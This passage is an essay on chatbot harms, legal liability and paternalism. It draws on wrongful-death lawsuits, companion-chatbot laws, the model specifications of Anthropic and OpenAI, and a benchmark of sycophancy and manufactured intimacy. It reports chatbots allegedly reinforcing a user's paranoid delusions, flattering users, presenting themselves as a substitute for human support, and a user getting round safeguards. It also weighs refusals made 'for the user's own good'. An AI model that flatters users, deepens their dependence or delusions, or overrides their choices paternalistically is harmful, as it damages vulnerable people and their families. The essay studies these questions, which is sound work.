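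Design and expression are hard to separate in a chatbot because its harm comes through words. One test for a design complaint is whether someone can state it without mentioning what the chatbot wrote. "It agrees with users whether or not they are right" passes, so the man with the brother could bring it, but "It misread my mother's will" fails.

### The killing of Suzanne Adams

According to police, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025). The lawsuit is one of the coordinated cases in San Francisco.

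Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court over his suicide. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause this lawsuit because it overlapped with the one over Adams's death. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His ruling allows both lawsuits to continue, but it doesn't decide whether ChatGPT contributed to either death.

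Seeborg's reasoning is still useful on warnings, because he pointed out that failure to warn depends on which risk the company knew about or should have known about. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, the risk that Soelberg would harm himself may not be the same as the risk that he would harm his mother. A company could therefore have failed to warn about one and not the other.

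The case also shows a limit of warnings in general. Even a perfect warning on Soelberg's screen, which might have shifted some responsibility to him, could not have shifted any to Adams, because she wasn't using the chatbot.

### What companies promise

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They also cite harm to critical thinking and treat sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users and makes them dependent.

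These remain allegations. But a claim about misleading promises has an advantage over one about defective design, because a company can mislead people about a service as easily as about a product. The states say OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable", and a company that does that has less reason to blame users for ignoring a disclaimer about mistakes.

### Google's "double-check" defence

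A German court has considered whether a disclaimer is enough. Two publishers found that Google's AI summaries falsely described their companies as scams with a history of fraud. *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* (Boyd, 2026) reports that Google relied on the notice under its summaries that AI can make mistakes and that readers should double-check. Google argued that people should know not to trust AI blindly, so checking was up to them.

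The court held Google liable, partly because the summary contained false statements that came from Google's program, not from the websites it was summarising. Google therefore couldn't claim that it had only passed on what other people had written. By July 2026, Google was planning to appeal.

Boyd compares Google to a friend who remarks that nobody is perfect and then gives confident but wrong directions. The remark is true, but you can't tell from it which turn to doubt. But the ruling is less helpful for cases like Raine, because the publishers were not the people Google had warned. Their reputations were damaged when other people read the summary, and they could not have prevented that by checking it.

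### Laws on companion chatbots

Lawsuits mostly follow harm, while legislators can impose duties in advance. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's Senate Bill 243 followed in January 2026. As enacted, they contain these main duties:

| Duty | California | New York | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referral to crisis services | Yes | Yes | Product-side, though the user must seek the help |
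| Tell users that the chatbot isn't human | If a reasonable person could be misled, and always for known minors | At the start and every three hours | User-side |
| Remind users to take a break | Every three hours, for known minors | No | User-side |
| Take reasonable steps against sexually explicit images and suggestions | For known minors | No | Product-side |
| Disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Yes | No | User-side |
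| Publish the protocol and report yearly on crisis referrals | Yes, with reports from July 2027 | No | Product-side |

The reminders are user-side measures because any benefit depends on what the user does next. Neither law requires a company to make its chatbot less sycophantic or to stop training it on users' approval. The man with the brother could talk every evening to a chatbot that complies with both laws and still be told he was right about the will.

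California's extra protections for minors apply when the company knows that a user is a minor, so they do little for a child who has lied about their age. California's law covers chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs, while New York's covers systems designed to simulate a continuing relationship. A company selling a general-purpose chatbot could probably argue more easily that New York's law doesn't apply to it.

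In California, people injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In New York, the attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's law also leaves a company's other legal duties in place, so a company that displays the reminders can still be sued for defective design.

Another Californian law, Assembly Bill 316, bars companies from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the user was partly at fault for misusing the system.

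### When a warning can shift responsibility

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, proposes a way to grade responsibility instead of assigning all of it to one party. He divides the making and use of an AI system into five layers of human decisions:

- **Layer 0:** choosing what the system should optimise for
- **Layer 1:** training it
- **Layer 2:** deploying it to particular people, with particular safeguards and warnings
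- **Layer 3:** using it
- **Layer 4:** watching for harm afterwards and correcting it

People at each layer bear more responsibility for a result the more specifically they intended it or the more easily they could have foreseen it. A company chooses the process that makes some kinds of chatbot answer more likely than others, though not the words the chatbot writes to a given user.

Hilbert illustrates this with a six-sided die that does damage only when the same number comes up five times in a row. The manufacturer doesn't intend any particular roll, and a clear warning about streaks might be enough to shift responsibility to the person rolling. Hilbert puts the chance of a streak at 0.01%, which is about right for one chosen number, but the chance for any number is 1 in 1,296, or about 0.08%. If a million people each rolled the die five times, the manufacturer could expect about 770 of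 them to suffer damage, without knowing which ones.

The warning works here because it describes the danger exactly and the user can see the danger coming. Someone who has rolled four sixes can put the die down. But a warning that a chatbot can make mistakes doesn't mention flattery, and the man with the brother has no way of noticing that he has reached the equivalent of a fourth six.

Responsibility is harder to divide when a user is in crisis. Suppose a woman reads a thorough warning in March that the chatbot may agree with false beliefs. In October, after four nights without sleep, she tells it that her neighbours have hidden a device in her ceiling. The warning is still accurate, but she can no longer use it, and the company's software has received messages that suggest something is wrong. Some of her responsibility should therefore shift to the company.

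Hilbert's account mostly supports this. He argues that a company takes on responsibility at Layer 2 when it sells a chatbot to several hundred thousand people who show signs of psychosis or mania. Layer 4 adds a continuing duty to notice harm and respond. But he gives users part of that duty, along with a duty to heed warnings, and the woman can't carry out either in October. The account needs to specify that a warning shifts responsibility to the user only while the user can act on it.

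Hilbert thinks responsibility can shift towards users who get around safeguards, though the company remains liable if its safeguards were inadequate. By OpenAI's account, Adam Raine was both in crisis and evading safeguards. Evading a safeguard can be a symptom of the crisis it is meant to address, so a court would have to ask whether the safeguards were reasonable for users in crisis, not just for curious or malicious ones.

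Proving a defect could be difficult, because nobody can easily trace a chatbot's answer to a particular decision in its training. Hilbert suggests a rebuttable presumption. If the harm was of a foreseeable kind, the court would assume a defect unless the company showed that it had taken adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The company already has the test results and training records, which a bereaved family does not.

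## Paternalism and who decides what is good for users

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices for their own good without their consent. The objection is that a duty to protect users' epistemic and emotional health turns AI developers into paternalists, because a company with that duty has to decide what is good for its users. If it trains a chatbot to protect people's friendships, for instance, it has taken a view on how much friendship a person needs, and it can press that view on hundreds of millions of people who never asked for it.

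### Mill's bridge

John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others: "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." One of his reasons was that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. He had no objection to warning people, arguing with them or pleading with them, as long as they were then free to decide.

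Mill also made exceptions. If a man is about to step onto a bridge we know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, we may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, we should warn him and let him choose, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* (1972) defined paternalism as interference with a person's liberty of action for reasons that concern only that person's own good. Chatbots can hardly coerce anyone, so most of what they do would fall outside this definition. Dworkin later widened it to include interference with how people reach their decisions, which covers a doctor who lies to a patient about her prognosis.

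He also separated people's means from their ends. Making a driver wear a seat belt corrects his means if he wants to arrive alive, but is much harder to justify if he has thought about it and cares more about comfort than safety.

### One request and six replies

Suppose a 34-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she has decided never to speak to her parents or brother again. She asks for help writing them a letter and says she wants only support, not questions or the other side of the story. Her messages don't show whether her father hit her for years or made a rude speech at her wedding.

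| Reply | What the chatbot does | What it respects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Writes the letter and tells her she is right | Her request, exactly as she made it | She may mistake its agreement for an independent opinion |
| Inform | Writes the letter and mentions that it has heard only her side | Her decision, and her interest in knowing what its support is worth | She hears something she asked not to hear |
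| Offer | Writes the letter and offers a second version that asks for six months apart | Her decision, and any doubts she has | She may take the offer as disapproval |
| Nudge | Writes "for now" where she would have written "for good" | Her freedom to change the wording | It works best if she doesn't notice |
| Refuse | Declines to help with the letter | Her freedom to write it without help | Someone escaping abuse loses support when she needs it |
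| Deceive | Claims, without evidence, that people who do this nearly always regret it | At most, her welfare as the developer sees it | Her decision rests on a falsehood |

Mill would not have objected to a chatbot informing a user or offering her an alternative. Nudging, a term Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized, means arranging a choice to steer people toward one option while leaving the others open. A nudge is mild if the user can see it, but close to deception if the chatbot slips wording into her letter that she will notice only if she rereads it. Refusing to help leaves her as free as she was before she asked, but refusing for her own good still treats her as unfit to make the decision.

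Complying is less respectful than it looks, because a chatbot that sincerely tells her that her father is in the wrong is claiming to know something it can't know, just as it did with the man and his brother. The best reply to an adult whose judgement is intact is probably to acknowledge that the decision is hers, make one offer and write the letter, without giving a verdict on the family. She will have to read one sentence she didn't want, but if she turns the offer down, the chatbot should drop it.

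The answer changes if she hasn't slept for three nights and writes that impostors have replaced her family. She is then closer to Mill's delirious man, and the chatbot has good reason to suggest that she see a doctor before sending the letter. Waiting is a fairly mild interference, because she can still send the letter next week.

It changes again if she is 14. A child needs an adult's help to leave home safely, but "talk to your parents" is dangerous advice when the parents are the problem. In its December 2025 principles for users aged 13 to 17, OpenAI tells its models to put teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals, and to encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help. It also wants them to neither condescend to teenagers nor treat them as adults.

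### Guidance that users have agreed to

Positive alignment, the proposal to build AI that supports human flourishing, is clearly open to the charge of paternalism. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that a developer could hide its own values in a model, push users towards them and present the pressure as kindness. They respond by distinguishing "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them act in line with their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals for them. One person could choose a system that only follows instructions, and another could choose one that tries to develop her abilities.

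The distinction works well when people can foresee their own weaknesses. Suppose a student asks her chatbot in September not to write essays for her, because she wants to learn. In November, with a deadline close, she tells it to write one. If it refuses, it is following her own rule. Dworkin discussed the similar case of Odysseus, who told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders, so that he could listen to the Sirens without steering towards them.

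But the earlier wish shouldn't always take priority. The student's mother may have gone into hospital on Saturday, which the student didn't foresee in September. A settled wish can also be worse than the later one. The man with the brother might, while still furious, tell his chatbot never to let him ring his brother. If he softens in the spring, the chatbot would be holding him to a view he had outgrown. A sensible compromise is to let people bind themselves for short periods, with a day's wait if they want to back out. Some casinos let gamblers ban themselves for a fixed time for much the same reason.

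Consent is harder to interpret when reliance develops afterwards. A man might sign up for an AI companion that always takes his side, knowing it will flatter him and liking the idea. A year later, he might have stopped seeing people and be unable to sleep when the service is down. He agreed to the flattery, but he could hardly have agreed to a dependence he had no way of predicting. Asking him again now doesn't settle the matter, because the companion has helped shape what he wants.

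Mill thought nobody could validly sell himself into slavery, because the contract would give up the freedom to change his mind. Part of his reasoning applies to subscriptions, though they are nothing like slavery, because consent is worth less once it has become hard to withdraw. A company that relies on users' consent should therefore ask for it again at intervals, starting early, while leaving is still easy.

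Users' consent also isn't enough, because many people never open a settings menu. The company still has to decide how its chatbot will treat everyone who hasn't chosen.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long documents describing how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), asks the model to consider a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate interests. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

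Askell and Carlsmith worry about paternalism too. Their list of faults includes lecturing people who haven't asked for ethical guidance and being condescending about users' ability to make informed decisions. They also think a crude protective rule could backfire. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't help the user, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user.

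Their standard of honesty rules out even white lies. If an owner asks whether they could have saved a pet that died of a preventable illness, Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that hindsight makes things look clearer than they were. The widow who asked whether her husband had been in pain would presumably get a similar answer. Askell and Carlsmith don't count role-play or a lie the user has requested as dishonest. Claude could therefore give the woman with the letter a one-sided pep talk if she asked for one, but it couldn't present a one-sided verdict on her father as its sincere view.

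OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks its rules by who can override them. In the October 2025 version, a user can set aside the rules against lying and sycophancy, but only by explicit instruction. The section "Respect real-world ties" is at the top level, so neither users nor outside developers can override it. It forbids any relationship with the user that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions".

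The woman's request involves both levels. She can turn off the criticism but not the protection of her ties to other people. In an OpenAI example close to her case, a user is thinking of dropping all their friends, who never understand them. The approved reply accepts that a short break can be fine, warns that talking to nobody may leave the user lonelier, and asks whether they have told their friends how they feel. That would be a terrible reply to someone whose father hit her. The rule doesn't require it, because leaving a violent family need not weaken anyone's capacity for human contact.

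The two documents may disagree about a man who has lived alone for thirty years and prefers his AI companion to meeting people. He has reflected on his reliance and endorses it, so Askell and Carlsmith's test seems to permit it. OpenAI's rule forbids a relationship that weakens his desire for company, even if he explicitly asks for such a relationship. This restriction is probably the clearest case of paternalism in either document, since it limits a considered choice about ends.

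OpenAI has generally tried to avoid deciding what is good for users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models chose which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society. A user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should therefore get it without having to justify it ethically first. But OpenAI also says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit rather than for "non-beneficial time-on-site", which requires someone to decide which time is beneficial.

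Respect for autonomy is itself a moral position. A critique in Lawfare describes the values in Anthropic's document as those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, which treat the independent individual as the basic unit of moral concern. Someone who grew up believing that duties to parents don't depend on how one feels might not find being told "it's your decision" neutral.

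OpenAI revised its text in August 2026 to clarify which kinds of relationship with teenagers are appropriate and how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

### Whether models comply

OpenAI concedes that its models don't fully follow its document. In March 2026 it released its own tests of its models, which cover as many of the document's rules as possible, with a few examples for each. It reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, and attributes a small part of this to judging old models by new rules.

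*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside test, although it measures models against its own design code, not either company's document. The researchers developed the code with advice from psychologists and people who work on user safety. Under the code, chatbots should be open about not being human and should avoid manufacturing intimacy or prolonging conversations beyond what the user asked for. An informed adult may override these defaults, for example by requesting role-play.

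The researchers sent 969 opening messages to 26 models, and another AI model judged the replies on 3,147 points. Grok 4.7 did best, breaking the code on 13.8% of the points. It still broke at least one rule in its replies to 32.2% of the messages, and GPT-6 Astra did so for 40.7%. The Claude Opus models' violation rate barely changed, from 30.8% of points in February 2026 to 28.6% in September. Across all the models, two of the most common failures were offering themselves as a substitute for human support (63% of the relevant checks) and flattery (54%). Violations became more common in longer conversations.

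These rates don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The researchers included a check only if at least one of three older models had failed it, and they had AI models rewrite two-thirds of the messages to make failures more likely. The results are more useful for comparing models.

Whether a reply is acceptable can also depend on who writes the code. OpenAI approves of telling a lonely user, "I'm here if you'd like to talk about what's on your mind". Huang and colleagues forbid a chatbot from presenting itself as a source of comfort to someone in distress, so the same reply might break their rule.

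### The protests over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, made it the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the model menu. Users protested almost at once. Some said they had lost a friend or a partner, and others complained that the new model was colder or that it had disrupted their work. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and Sam Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work had been a mistake.

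By early October, according to OpenAI, it had begun redirecting conversations that showed signs of acute distress to models it thought would handle them better, even when the user had selected an older kind of model such as GPT-4o. ChatGPT would name the model in use if the user asked.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because only paying subscribers had the option and most users weren't subscribers. The fifteen days' notice was shorter than what OpenAI gave in May, when users of GPT-4.5 got thirty days and users of o3, a reasoning model, got ninety. The removal was not very surprising, since GPT-4o was already a "legacy" model by January, but its users had told the company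 about their attachment more publicly than users of any other model.

The protests almost certainly reflect some real loss. A novelist who had spent a year adjusting her prompts to one model's style lost something useful, and she may not have been unhealthily dependent on it. The housebound woman's main source of company would have sounded different overnight, and people can reasonably mind that.

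Some users may also have been emotionally reliant on the model. People who describe a model as a partner may be distressed enough by its removal to lose sleep or miss work, and experiments have found that people like flattering chatbots, so part of what users missed may have been the flattery. But an angry post doesn't show whether its writer still sees friends, and people who post aren't a fair sample of people who used the model, so nobody can estimate from the protests how many users were reliant. A user can also be reliant and still suffer a loss, as with the housebound woman, and her reliance would be a reason to give her more notice, not to dismiss her complaint.

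OpenAI's decision to replace GPT-4o in August may not have been paternalistic, because a company can replace a product for its own convenience. Redirecting distressed users to another model is a better example of paternalism, because the company overrode their choice of model for their own good. Restoring GPT-4o only to subscribers raises a different worry, because anyone who had come to depend on the free version had to pay to keep using it.

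### Watching users and getting them wrong

A company can treat users in crisis differently from users who are well only if it examines what they write. A model already processes each message to answer it, so adjusting its reply to an obvious crisis adds little intrusion. The intrusion grows if the company links conversations over months, lets employees read them or shares them with others. OpenAI says that it automatically monitors for violations of its usage policies. It may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police after a person has reviewed the case.

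Some of that is hard to object to when another person's life is in danger, and Mill's principle would allow it. It is much harder to justify when users endanger only themselves. People who think a company might report them may also stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, including to a chatbot that would have directed them to help.

Mistakes are unavoidable because the condition is rare. By OpenAI's estimate, about 700 users in every million show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and about 10,000 by mistake, so roughly 94% of the people it flagged would be well. Even if it wrongly flagged only 0.1%, about six in ten would be well. (The error rates here are invented.)

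The harm done by mistakenly flagging a user depends on what happens to her next. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to "universal truths" and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day. The approved reply encourages rest and a talk with a professional or someone close, and doesn't look for flights. This may help if the user is manic, but if she is happy and just sleeping badly, she will feel insulted and look for flights herself. That does little harm, but a locked account or a visit from the police would do much more, so the company should be more certain before it intervenes more strongly.

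Protecting children raises the same problem. A company that gives teenagers special protection has to work out which users are teenagers, and that means estimating or checking the ages of adults as well.

### Whether any design is neutral

Defenders of a duty of care reply to this objection that nobody could build a hands-off chatbot. Every chatbot's replies have a tone, a length and a way of ending, and each affects what people do next. In March 2026, OpenAI updated a model to cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…". The change was a decision to influence users less, but the earlier version had been encouraging them to keep talking, whether or not anyone at OpenAI had intended it.

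Training on users' ratings isn't neutral either, because the developer has decided for them that approval in the moment is a good enough guide. The model steers people towards whatever earned high scores, and a chatbot that always agrees with the man about the will influences him at least as much as one that tells him to ask a solicitor. Denton and colleagues also warn that people who rely on AI may absorb the views of the world built into its answers.

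The reply succeeds against the view that a company avoids paternalism by giving people whatever they rate highly. But it doesn't make every kind of influence equally acceptable. A canteen has to put some food at eye level, but that doesn't entitle it to stop people from buying cake. It still matters whether users know about the influence, can turn it off and can weigh the reasons behind it, and whether it serves them or the company.

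Much of what critics call paternalism isn't paternalistic, because it leaves users' choices alone. A company that trains flattery out of its model, for example, stops giving users something they didn't ask for. Time limits and rules that no adult can override are different, because they stop people from doing what they have decided to do.

A law against selling flattering chatbots would be more paternalistic towards some users than others. Dworkin called a restriction "impure" paternalism when it limits one group to protect another that could have protected itself, as a ban on making cigarettes would limit manufacturers for the sake of smokers. Users who can't tell that a chatbot is flattering them can't protect themselves, so for them the law would be closer to ordinary consumer protection. It would be paternalistic towards an adult who knows the chatbot is flattering her and wants it to.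 A non-flattering default that she could switch off would protect the other users without overruling her.
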